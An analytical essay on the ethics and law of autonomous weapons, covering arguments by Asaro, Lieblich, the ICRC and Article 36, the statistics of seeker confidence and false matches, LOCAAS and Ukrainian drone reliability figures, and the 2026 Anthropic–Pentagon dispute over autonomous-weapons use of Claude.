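The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defends a strict version of the first premise. He argues that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life, "in each and every use of force". Pressing a button isn't always enough, because the person also needs training, relevant information and time to think, and must be accountable for the result. Asaro thinks a poorly trained person who sits at a screen confirming one listed target after another may be no better than an automaton.

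Asaro's main reason is that applying the laws of war takes interpretation. For example, a civilian who takes part in the fighting can lose their protection from attack. ICRC guidance sets three conditions: the act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. Someone has to understand what the civilian is doing and why to judge whether these are met. Asaro compares this to a court, where he would not accept a machine as judge however well it performed, because people are entitled to have someone consider whether a rule fits their case.

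This argument is more persuasive when the target is a person than when it is a radar, because recognising a military radar takes little interpretation. However, a radar often has a crew, so Asaro's principle would still cover many attacks by a Harpy.

Asaro also says that if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than people can, it could simply advise them. That would work for an operator with a video link. If the link is down, the machine cannot advise the operator, and the army must either let it act alone or give up the attack.

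Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, defend a similar premise using administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. They argue that modern war largely consists of states using power over individuals, so an army owes those individuals some of the duties that officials owe the public. One is to consider each case on its merits. An official who commits in advance to applying a rule, whatever the circumstances, has "fettered" their discretion.

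Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a presentation to a CCW meeting, says that the duty to exercise discretion lasts until the moment before someone pulls the trigger. A weapon cannot exercise discretion at that moment, so whoever launches it has fettered their own discretion. He argues that exercising discretion shows respect for the person affected and leads to better decisions in the long run, because nobody can foresee every situation. He also suspects a double standard. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and he questions whether states that protect their own citizens this way may use automated decisions to kill other people.

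Lieblich cites a case in which a British ministry refused to pay grants on items that cost less than £25 each, although the company British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to have such a rule as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. Administrative law therefore lets officials decide in advance if somebody can still notice an exceptional case. This supports Lieblich's conclusion for a weapon without a link, because the operator of a Harpy cannot find out during the flight that there is a clinic next to the radar.

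Armies also limit their soldiers' discretion on purpose. A soldier ordered to attack is not usually supposed to reconsider whether the attack is a good idea. But soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, so they have to pay attention to what is in front of them. A seeker can abort an attack only in situations its developers anticipated.

Defenders of these weapons reply that the commander exercised discretion before the launch. Lieblich answers that a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not exercised discretion over it, and that a weapon a commander can predict exactly must be too simple to meet the complex standards in the laws of war. The second claim is not true everywhere. The CAPTOR mine, for example, was simple, but there were no civilians at its depth to distinguish from combatants.

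Lieblich accepts that nobody can recall a bullet or a rocket either, but he says the time between firing and impact is normally too short for circumstances to change. That does not cover the Tomahawk missiles of the 1980s, which could fly towards a building for over an hour and could not be recalled. A bus might have parked outside during the flight. The crew had chosen a particular target but could not reconsider, so Lieblich's duty demands more than the first premise.

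### When every object in the area is a lawful target

Suppose five enemy warships are sailing together in the open ocean, with no other ship within 100 km. An operator fires a missile that will home in on one of them, but the operator does not know which one. All five are lawful targets, so the operator does not seem to need any more information.

This operator has at least chosen a particular formation, which the GGE would probably count as a specific group of targets. The case would be different if the operator knew of no ships and sent a weapon to wait in case some came. The ICRC says the risks to civilians are easier to manage on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, but it would still call the waiting weapon autonomous because nobody chose the ship.

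One reason to want a person to consider the particular ship anyway is that a lawful target can stop being one. Lieblich argues that soldiers are legitimate targets partly because of the threat they are presumed to pose, so someone must still be able to notice that a soldier is wounded or has surrendered. Warships can surrender too, and a seeker that recognises the outline of a hull will not detect that one has done so.

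The other reason is that the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, think it is important that people can show more restraint than the law demands. An officer might spare a damaged ship that is heading home full of casualties, even though sinking it would be lawful. They consider this an objection to autonomous weapons even if such weapons followed the rules better than people do. In a shorter version of the argument, they say that critics cannot rule out that future weapons will comply with the law, so an objection that depends on present technology may not last.

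It is hard to say how much this restraint is worth. People at war also take revenge when they are free to, and a crew that fires at one chosen ship from 100 km away may know nothing about the casualties on board. The argument therefore supports looking at targets before attacking them, whether a person or a machine selects them.

In the original case, all five ships are lawful targets, which may be enough to justify the attack. But it does not mean that the operator chose the ship that sank. If the missile hits the second ship instead of the fourth, nobody on the operator's side preferred that outcome, and the difference probably matters little to anyone except the two crews.

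### What the operator does not know

The ICRC bases its reasoning about unpredictability on the second premise. It says all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, because the user doesn't know the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The unpredictability increases if the weapon searches a larger area for longer, can strike more often, or operates somewhere busy.

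Machine learning adds another kind of unpredictability because its workings are opaque in any setting. A Harpy over an empty sea has a little of the first kind and almost none of the second, while a drone using learned image recognition over a town has plenty of both.

The ICRC then points out that international law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. If users could not reasonably anticipate what would trigger a strike, they could not limit its effects or explain afterwards why the weapon hit one thing and not another. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

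Article 36 (2019), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, calls the operator's uncertainty about the weapon's effects a "window of uncertainty". It adds that target profiles rely on proxies such as weight, heat, sound or radar signature. A farmer's lorry may have the same weight or heat as an army one, so the window is wider than the search area alone would make it.

A defender could reply that people often predict results well without knowing the particular cases. An insurance company knows roughly how many houses will burn down next year, but not which ones. Similarly, the operator of a Harpy may be confident that it will hit an enemy radar without knowing which one. Not knowing which object the weapon will hit endangers civilians only if some of the possible objects are civilian or have civilians nearby.

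The ICRC's recommendations fit this reply quite well. The ICRC would let armies use some autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, because their status rarely changes. It contrasts these with a civilian car that soldiers are using when an operator launches the weapon but have returned by the time it strikes. So the premise is true, but it does not show that every autonomous weapon is dangerously unpredictable. An insurer has many years of records, whereas the operator of a new drone may have none.

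The ICRC is less convincing when it claims that autonomous weapons "actually weaken precision and accuracy" because their users know less about the eventual target. It proposes comparing people who attack targets they have chosen with people who leave the specific target open. This is a better comparison than one between humans and machines, but the definition alone doesn't show which kind of attack is more accurate. That depends on how often the weapon hits the wrong object, as in the example of the lone tractor, and the ICRC gives no error rates for either kind.

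The ICRC (2019) had earlier pointed to civilian industry standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars, which set strict requirements for supervision, for intervention or a fail-safe, and for predictability. An operator cannot supervise a drone or intervene once its link has failed, so its fail-safe and predictability matter even more.

### Does a choice need an agent?

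Robillard's "no killer robots, just us" is partly an objection to the third premise. If a seeker has no mind, it may seem wrong to say it chooses anything.

Article 36 mostly avoids this problem by describing a process. *Target profiles* (Moyes 2019) divides the process into three parts: sensors produce data, an analysis of the data determines what happens, and the weapon applies force at a specific time and place if certain conditions are met. No person is involved within the "envelope" of time and space in which this happens. Article 36's *Sensor-based targeting systems*, by Anna Turek, accordingly proposes defining autonomous weapons as systems that apply force automatically on the basis of sensor-based targeting. This definition covers the Harpy without attributing any decision to it.

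Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, adds that operators also rely on the profile to understand what a weapon can do. This slightly supports the opposing view, that the human makes the choice, because an operator who knows the profile knows something about whatever the weapon will hit.

A thing without a mind can still determine an outcome that people left open, as a lottery machine does. But selecting a target takes more than that, because wind can determine where a shell lands and we wouldn't say that the wind selected a target. A seeker also sorts objects, steering towards some and passing over others because of their characteristics. That seems enough for "select", the word used in most definitions of autonomous weapons, although it isn't enough to make the weapon deserve blame.

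The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, quoted at the start of a Geneva Academy briefing, writes that if the decision to kill is purely automatic, the only human who directly causes the death is the victim. In the hills, the radar crew triggered the attack by switching on its radar, but it didn't decide to be attacked. Someone can therefore trigger a weapon without deciding what it does, and the same may be true of a seeker.

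Machines can also displace human judgement to different degrees. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that battlefield software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, displaces human judgement because it takes the initiative and interprets ambiguous information. For example, it might direct another sensor to look at a suspicious lorry and then revise its plan. A Harpy does very little of this, so by Davidovic's criteria it displaces much less judgement, even though it selects which radar to attack.

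The third premise is therefore defensible if "settles" means that the seeker's sorting determined an outcome that people had left open. Whether to call this a choice is largely a question of wording. The premise would be false if it meant that the seeker had deliberated.

### Homing missiles and other old weapons

Scharre and Horowitz objected that if a homing missile selects its own target, autonomous weapons have existed for decades and the debate concerns nothing new. Wood notes that a broad definition covers anti-radiation missiles, certain anti-armour weapons and automatic point defences.

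The ICRC accepts most of this. In its view, the autonomous weapons already in use include air defences on ships and bases, similar systems that protect tanks, loitering weapons that hunt radars, and "certain missiles and sensor-fused munitions" used against warships and tanks. It doesn't want to ban all of them. It wants states to turn the limits that armies already observe into law, including those on the types of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians.

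Campaigners take a similar approach. Moyes (2019), in *A structure for regulating ‘autonomy’ in weapons systems*, proposes a broad category that covers weapons with sensors and target profiles. States would prohibit some of these weapons and impose obligations on users of the rest. *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE by the international coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged states to keep the definition wide so that they could work out prohibitions and obligations within it.

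Asaro relies more on exemptions. He calls mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defences precursors of autonomous weapons. He says negotiators could debate whether to exempt borderline cases, such as defences against ballistic missiles and reactive armour, which explodes outwards when something hits a tank. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* also allows full autonomy for some defensive systems that target objects.

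So these critics would not have to condemn every homing missile. But if an attack that no human decided on is acceptable when the target is a warship, the lack of a human decision isn't always wrong, and the critics need another reason to object when the target is a person.

The ICRC's practical reason is that a person's legal status depends on context and can change in seconds, for example when a soldier drops a rifle and raises their hands, and no target profile captures this well. Its moral reason is that such an attack reduces a human life to sensor data. The moral reason is hard to limit to attacks on people in the open, because a missile that sinks a frigate may kill 200 sailors whom nobody considered individually. The ICRC acknowledges that its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, and says they are "most acute" for those that target people directly.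 The practical reason is the better basis for treating warships differently.

#### What existing weapons show about the standard

Bode and Watts argue that decades of adding sensors and automation to weapons have gradually reduced the judgement that people exercise over specific attacks. In their view, each new weapon then sets a precedent for how much control counts as acceptable, without anyone having openly debated the change. They therefore disagree with armies, which often cite long use as evidence that a practice is acceptable. In a 2023 post for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts complain that diplomats tend to treat current practice as best practice, when it may also show what they should prohibit.

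Early loitering munitions such as the Harpy mainly hunted radars, but 14 of the 24 catalogued munitions have target profiles for people, and manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas. Some munitions may be able to attack without human approval even if armies do not use them that way. The maker of the Kargu-2 advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before denying that the munition attacks without an operator. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

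This is good evidence that armies could quickly give up more control, perhaps through a software update, but weaker evidence that the standard has already fallen. Most current loitering munitions are advertised as keeping a human in the loop, whereas the older Harpy does not, so by that measure control has increased. The range of targets has clearly widened, however, and now includes people and vehicles in towns, where a mistake is more likely to kill civilians.

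The ICRC's account of current practice may also be out of date. In 2021 it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from landmines. If Fedorov was right that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, governments that want to prohibit such weapons can no longer say that a ban would only confirm what armies already do.

### Responsibility without a decision

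A person can be responsible for an attack without having decided on its target, though both sides sometimes argue as if this were impossible. Navies, for example, hold a captain responsible if the ship runs aground while the captain is asleep and another officer is steering. The captain is answerable for the ship and how the crew runs it, even though someone else chose the course.

Australian military doctrine similarly distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (deciding and leading), according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Many Western armies also practise "mission command", in which commanders state their intent and set limits while subordinates make decisions on the spot.

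When a commander delegates to a subordinate, however, a person still decides on the target. Asaro accepts that commanders may hand authority to another responsible person, whom they must then oversee, but not to a machine. When a commander orders the launch of a weapon that searches for targets, there may be someone who is answerable for the attack but nobody who decided on its particular target.

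The critics can accept that people remain responsible. The ICRC says that humans, not weapons, must follow the laws of war and answer for violations. Asaro co-founded ICRAC to campaign against these weapons, yet the group's paper *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* accepts that a commander who upholds the duty to distinguish civilians might lawfully direct an autonomous weapon against military objectives, even though technical limitations could lead to an unintended result.

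Someone can also make a decision and bear little responsibility for it. The person at Asaro's screen decides, in a minimal sense, to approve each target, but lacks the time and information to do it properly. Asaro would put much of the blame on whoever designed the system.

A commander's responsibility depends on what they decided. If a Harpy hits a decoy transmitter beside a school, the commander may be at fault for not finding out about the school, or for sending the munition when they couldn't find out. That might be a serious wrong, but it is different from deciding to attack a school. A government could close Sparrow's "responsibility gap" by making commanders liable for everything their weapons hit, but this would not mean the commanders had chosen those targets.

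### Tracking and tracing

Wood rejects Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's account of meaningful control. In a 2018 article, they set two conditions for such control, which they adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
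- *Tracing*: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other, or meet either of them only in part.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A trained operator sends a Harpy into empty hills | Good, because a matching signal nearly always means an enemy radar and little else matters there | Good |
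| The same attack, but with a clinic next to one radar | Partial, because the seeker responds to the radar but not to the patients | Good, if the operator understood that the seeker would ignore a clinic |
| A drone loses a marked lorry and attacks a similar one, and the pilot did not know it could do this | Partial, because the drone responds to lorries but not to the pilot's reason for marking that one | Poor for the pilot, but perhaps good for an official who approved this mode |

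In the second case, the operator understands the weapon and can answer for the attack, but something that should affect the attack doesn't. Asking only whether a human was in control would miss this. In the third case, the person responsible, if there is one, had never heard of this attack.

The two conditions do not fully support the critics, because neither requires anyone to have chosen the particular target. In the first case, the operator has a good deal of control over the attack but does not know which radar the munition will destroy. Someone who accepts the first premise would say that this control is still not a decision about that radar, while someone who rejects the premise could say that this control is all we should ask for.

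Tracking also depends on facts that the operator cannot see. The patients were in the clinic whether or not anyone knew about them, so the operator may wrongly believe that a weapon will respond to everything important in the area. Tracing depends more on what the operator knows about the weapon. A pilot who has only read a sales brochure may accept full responsibility for a drone without understanding it well enough to meet the tracing condition.

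## What counts as confidence in a sensor

A sales brochure might tell a pilot that a drone recognises missile launchers "with 95% confidence". The figure could stand for several quite different things:

- A confidence score is the number that a recognition program attaches to a match.
- A calibrated probability is a score that agrees with how often matches with that score are right.
- A reliability rate is how often a weapon finds its targets in tests, or mistakes other things for them.
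- An operator's justified belief is how sure the operator has good reason to be that this attack will hit what it should.

Each of these can be high while the next is low. A program may give its matches scores of 0.95 when only half are right. A program that reports only the clearest one in ten launchers may be right about 95% of those, but it will do badly in a test because it misses the other nine. A weapon that did very well in tests may give its operator little reason for confidence on a road full of civilian lorries.

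### From a score to a probability

A typical recognition program first produces a raw number for each class it can recognize, then converts these numbers into scores. Suppose the raw numbers for a vehicle are 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". The program raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each number, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each result by their total, which gives "launcher" a score of 0.94.

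The scores for the three classes add up to one, as probabilities would. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that this procedure doesn't guarantee that the scores match how often the program is right. If training had left the raw numbers twice as large, the launcher would have scored over 0.99, with the classes still ranked in the same order. The program would also give a tractor three scores that add up to one, even though "tractor" is not one of the classes.

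Some newer programs search for whatever a user describes, and their scores can depend on the wording. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant images, warns that the same object may score 0.78 with one description and 0.15 with another.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a program is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its matches with a score of 0.8 are right. If the program gives 100 vehicles a score of 0.8 for "launcher" and only 50 are launchers, it is overconfident.

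A program can be well calibrated and still be bad at recognition. If 5 of the 25 vehicles in an area are launchers, a program that gave every vehicle a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone tell the launchers from the other vehicles.

Engineers can correct a badly calibrated program by running it on pictures whose contents they know and adjusting its scores to fit the results. One common method divides all the raw numbers by a constant, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle without changing which class ranks first. But this needs labelled pictures from the kind of place where the program will work, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a new area often has none. It proposes estimating the program's accuracy there instead. That may help, but the calibration then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

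Calibration often fails on unfamiliar scenes. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a program may become overconfident about some classes or sizes of object and underconfident about others, so an operator cannot correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each one.

Correcting a program's confidence scores may not restore its ability to detect objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration improved a program's confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. It also describes a study in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a program on one collection of driving images and tested it on another. At the cut-off score they chose, most of the program's errors were missed objects.

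Missing a target can increase the risk of a weapon striking the wrong object. If a drone fails to detect a launcher, it may keep searching, and every further vehicle it examines is another chance of a false match.

### Launchers and lorries

Suppose tests have shown that a seeker matches 95% of launchers and 2% of lorries. An operator sends it to an area where intelligence has reported five launchers. How many of its matches will be right depends on what else is there:

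| What is in the area | Launchers matched, on average | Lorries matched, on average | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 launchers and 20 lorries | 4.75 | 0.4 | about 92% |
| 5 launchers and 200 lorries | 4.75 | 4 | about 54% |
| no launchers and 20 lorries | 0 | 0.4 | none |
| no launchers and 200 lorries | 0 | 4 | none |

The seeker performs equally well in every row. It is 47.5 times as likely to match a launcher as a lorry (95% divided by 2%), so the odds that a match is right are 47.5 times the ratio of launchers to lorries. Those odds are about 12 to 1 when there is one launcher for every four lorries, but only about 1.2 to 1 when there is one for every 40.

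The same thing happens to a calibrated score. Suppose engineers calibrated the program where there was one launcher for every four lorries, and 90% of the vehicles that scored 0.9 were launchers. If the program then runs where there is one launcher for every 40 lorries, only about 47% of the vehicles with that score will be launchers, even if every vehicle looks as it did before.

The launchers may also have left. A single munition that examined all 20 lorries would then have about a one-in-three chance of mistaking at least one for a launcher, and with 200 lorries the chance would be 98%. The seeker gives no warning that the launchers are gone. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that ordinary detection programs do not produce a probability that an area is empty, so engineers have nothing to calibrate. In the paper's attempt to derive such a probability from the programs'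 scores, a standard correction cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for patches of one size, but for other sizes the error returned to roughly its original level.

An operator usually does not know whether the launchers have left. If there is a 50% chance that they have, and 200 lorries are in the area, a munition that attacks its first match will hit a launcher on fewer than one in three flights. An operator who remembered only the brochure's 95% figure would greatly overestimate the chance of hitting a launcher.

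Good information about the area can make up for a poor seeker. If a reconnaissance drone shows that a small valley contains launchers and no other vehicles, even a seeker that mistook half of all lorries for launchers would make no false matches there. The operator's confidence therefore depends on knowing what is in the area, which the operator of a distant Hornet drone does not.

#### Improving the seeker

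A better seeker would help too. To be right 92% of the time among 200 lorries, it would have to falsely match only 0.2% of them instead of 2%. Testers would need a run of about 1,500 lorries without a false match to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.2%, because a seeker with a true rate of 0.2% would produce such a run only about 5% of the time. The run would have to consist of 1,500 different cases, not 1,500 frames of the same lorry.

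An average false-match rate can also hide errors concentrated in one type of vehicle. Suppose the testers use 50 models of lorry, and the seeker always mistakes one model for a launcher but never the other 49. Its false-match rate in the test is 2%. If a haulage company near the target owns only lorries of that one model, the seeker will mistake all of them for launchers.

#### "Sufficient confidence" in US policy

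Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense expects this confidence to come from testing, training and procedures. The directive does not define sufficient confidence with a number, but it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum reliability thresholds. Officials must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that require more tests.

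This rule is sensible for slow changes, such as a move from desert to forest. It helps less at harvest time, when the number of lorries on a road might go from 20 to 200 in a morning. The test results would still be valid, but the operator would need to know about the harvest.

### How LOCAAS counted its errors

The tests of LOCAAS, the launcher-hunting weapon that the Pentagon never put into service, are a good historical example of how a government can measure reliability. The *Supplemental Information Annex*, written for the programme's contractors in the late 1990s, describes the seeker and its recognition software as the riskiest part of the design. It defines two rates:

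- The probability of target report is the number of targets the seeker correctly reported, divided by the number it had an opportunity to report.
- The false target attack rate is the number of other objects it wrongly reported as targets, divided by the total area it searched.

The first corresponds to the 95% in the example. The second does not correspond to the 2%, because it counts errors per square kilometre instead of per lorry. This makes some sense, since a seeker flying over open country also examines sheds, rocks and bushes, which nobody could count. But the rate then depends on the landscape as well as the seeker. The annex specified a search area of more than 50 square kilometres. If 50 square kilometres contained 20 lorries, the seeker in the example would make 0.8 false reports per 100 square kilometres. With 200 lorries, it would make 8.

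The annex required realistic test scenarios for Southwest Asia, North East Asia and Eastern Europe, each specifying the terrain, the weather, the likely countermeasures and the density of other objects. One planned guided flight targeted a launcher for the Scud-B, a Soviet-designed missile, parked among "confuser" vehicles, and another added a bus. So that contractors did not score their own work, government staff flew on the test aircraft, took possession of the data, held some of it back for later scoring and calculated all the official results.

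Even this careful scheme would not have shown an operator how likely LOCAAS was to hit civilians. It counted a military vehicle not on the mission's target list as a false target, just as it did the bus. The probability of target report also covers only targets the seeker came across, so in a real attack it would be the same whether or not the launchers had left. The rates LOCAAS had to achieve were in a classified appendix. A programme briefing slide, *Critical Targets*, claimed that the weapon attacked launchers "versus other targets" and would minimise collateral damage, but it gave no error rates.

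### Recognition in unfamiliar places

A reliability rate is useful to an operator only if the tests resembled the attack. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how a change of surroundings can affect vehicle recognition. The images came from synthetic aperture radar, which makes a picture of the ground from its own radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. A Harpy, by contrast, detects other people's radars. A neural network had to identify which of 40 civilian vehicle models each image showed.

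The network was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the two simple scenes it had trained on, but 22.8% of the time on images from three more cluttered scenes. Guessing would have been right 2.5% of the time.

Shaya then covered up the vehicles. In the dataset's standard test, which uses the same scenes for training and testing, a network given only the background still identified the right vehicle model 63.3% of the time, because it had learned which vehicles went with which surroundings. In the new scenes, relying on the background reduced accuracy, which rose to 30.8% when the network was given only the vehicle.

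High scores on a familiar test can therefore mean very little. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer dataset, reports that more than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, a set of images from the 1990s showing ten types of military vehicle. Shaya's network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of the images, but it still got 73.3% right when everything except a narrow frame around the edge of each picture was blacked out.

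Shaya also tested the network on vehicles that were poorly represented in training. The training images showed 30 vehicle models from the angle used in the test, but showed the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and mistook them for one of the other 30 in 89.5% of cases. It had done better, with 22.4% correct, when the training images showed none of the 40 models from the test angle. The network seems to have used the viewing angle itself as a clue to the model.

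Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the network had to choose one of the 40 names and Shaya did not publish its scores, so the study does not show that the scores were high. It is also a single-author preprint about civilian vehicles. However, the dataset's creators had tested other networks on the same change of scene and found accuracies between 12.9% and 33.6%, so the sharp drop in accuracy does not seem to be specific to one network.

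Shaya suggests that a system should compare the angle of each image with those in its library and send the image to an analyst if the difference is too large. A drone without a link cannot consult an analyst, but it could still refrain from attacking the vehicle if its developers had programmed it to.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection programs, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 frames filmed at military sites in France and Norway. None of the frames could have been in the programs' training data, and some showed vehicles partly hidden by trees or rain. The researchers came from the European research organisations TNO and Fraunhofer and from several arms and electronics companies.

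The best program reached an average precision of 27.1% on pictures taken from the air. This measure combines the share of a program's reports that are right with the share of objects it finds. A report counted as right only if the box the program drew overlapped the real object well enough. The figure does not mean that a drone would hit 27% of its targets. Some of the errors would hardly matter in an attack, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel out of the box.

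The study shows that an army cannot rely on a free program from the internet to find tanks, and the researchers conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Ukraine has a lot of military footage, so its programs should do better, though the study does not show by how much. The study also does not test how often a program mistakes a farmer's vehicle for a military one, because the researchers put tanks, army lorries and civilian cars in one class called "vehicle".

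### Figures from Ukraine

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that software guidance in the final stretch of flight raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One or two drones were then often enough for a target that had previously taken eight or nine.

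CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone manufacturers, not on a controlled trial. People who use these drones every day probably know roughly how often they hit, but manufacturers have a commercial reason to overstate the rate. The figures are also imprecise. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the report as saying the chance of a hit increased "three- or four-fold", but the two ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

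More importantly, this hit rate measures how often a drone reaches a vehicle that a pilot has marked, not how well it recognises targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves. A drone could reach the marked vehicle 80% of the time and still be very bad at telling an army lorry from a farmer's.

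Other figures are weaker. United24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a claim that AI-assisted targeting can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, but describes no test. For the Hornet, which searches for its own targets, Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports a "success rate above 80%", citing a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel cannot count the Hornets that hit nothing, and it may want to alert its readers to a threat, though it has no obvious reason to flatter a Ukrainian weapon.

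A Ukrainian drone soldier called Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. But CSIS writes that the most widely used guidance system can follow targets at up to 80 km/h. Both could be true, since a lorry is easier to follow on a good road than across a rough field.

The trials that Ukraine's defence ministry held with Brave1 had a clearer design because every drone had the same task. Such a trial can measure how often a drone finds its target, but it can measure false matches only if the organisers also put tractors and civilian lorries on the range.

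The published figures on drones that choose among the objects they find come from makers, officials, soldiers and people who follow the war online. No independent source appears to have published how often these drones attack the wrong target. Rob Lee has said that the recognition software in Russian drones produces a great many false positives, which suggests that the rate may be high, but he gave no number.

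### Radar signals and images

Accidental false matches should be much rarer for a weapon that homes on radar signals than for one that matches images, although armies do not publish the rates that would confirm this. A radar-homing seeker can measure a signal's frequency, the length and spacing of its pulses, and how often the beam sweeps past. These stay much the same by day, at night and in fog, and few civilian transmitters share all of them with an air-defence radar. A lorry's appearance, by contrast, changes with the viewing angle, the season and whether a tarpaulin covers its load.

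A distinctive signal gives less protection against deliberate imitation than against accidental matches. Suppose an area contains five real radars and 200 other transmitters, and only 0.01% of the others would match the profile by accident. Over 99% of matches would then be right. If the enemy added five decoys that copy the signal, only about half of matches would be right. Similarly, in image recognition, five dummy launchers that matched as often as real ones would reduce the 92% in the earlier example to about 48%.

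The Decoder reports that Ukrainian recognition programs are meant to spot decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes. This is possible, since software can compare details that a pilot would overlook, but it is a design goal and not a test result. Striking a decoy in an empty field only wastes a munition, but it can harm people if the enemy has put the decoy near them, carelessly or on purpose.

Exported and copied equipment weakens both methods. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed air-defence systems such as the S-300, so a signal may reveal the type of radar without revealing whose it is. A picture of a tank may likewise reveal its type but not its side. The military vehicles that Liezenga and colleagues tested on included T-72 tanks, a Soviet design, although the filming took place in France and Norway. Soldiers paint markings on their vehicles partly for this reason, but a camera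 may not pick up the markings under mud or from a kilometre away. A weapon that homes on a radar type needs to search an area where only the enemy operates that type.

Civilian look-alikes are mainly a problem for sensors that rely on images. Airports, ships and weather stations also use radar, but a narrow radar profile can exclude most of them. No profile of an army lorry can be as narrow if the army buys the same model as a building firm, because the lorries then differ only in what they carry and who drives them, and an aerial picture may show neither.

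Even a perfect match doesn't account for the target's surroundings, such as a clinic next to a radar. A camera might record people nearby, but the software won't respond to them unless its developers trained it to detect them and call off the attack. In 2026 a strike hit a primary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg story on NDTV. No seeker is known to have chosen that target, but the school's location shows how close civilians can be to an object correctly identified as military. An operator therefore needs more than confidence that a weapon will hit the right object to be confident that the attack is right.

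### Unreliability and principle in the Anthropic dispute

In February 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, was arguing with Anthropic over its AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive explained why in a public statement.

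Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gives a different kind of reason for each exception. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He writes that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He adds that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable.

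We can tell the two kinds of objection apart by asking what would happen if the technology worked perfectly. Better surveillance software would strengthen the objection to surveillance, because the government could learn even more about people's lives, but a sufficiently reliable weapon would remove most of Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons. In the forum thread *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), a commenter called quinn noticed this difference and found it "weird" that one of the company's red lines was moral while the other amounted to "not wrong but early".

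Amodei writes that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the "critical judgment" of professional troops, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. Some of this is about reliability in a broad sense. But testers can score a seeker on whether it tells launchers from lorries, because each vehicle is one or the other. They would find it much harder to score a decision to spare a damaged ship full of casualties, because good officers might disagree about it.

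The Pentagon did not respond with evidence that the models were reliable. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI to develop weapons that work without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. The public argument was largely about whether a company may restrict how an army uses its product.

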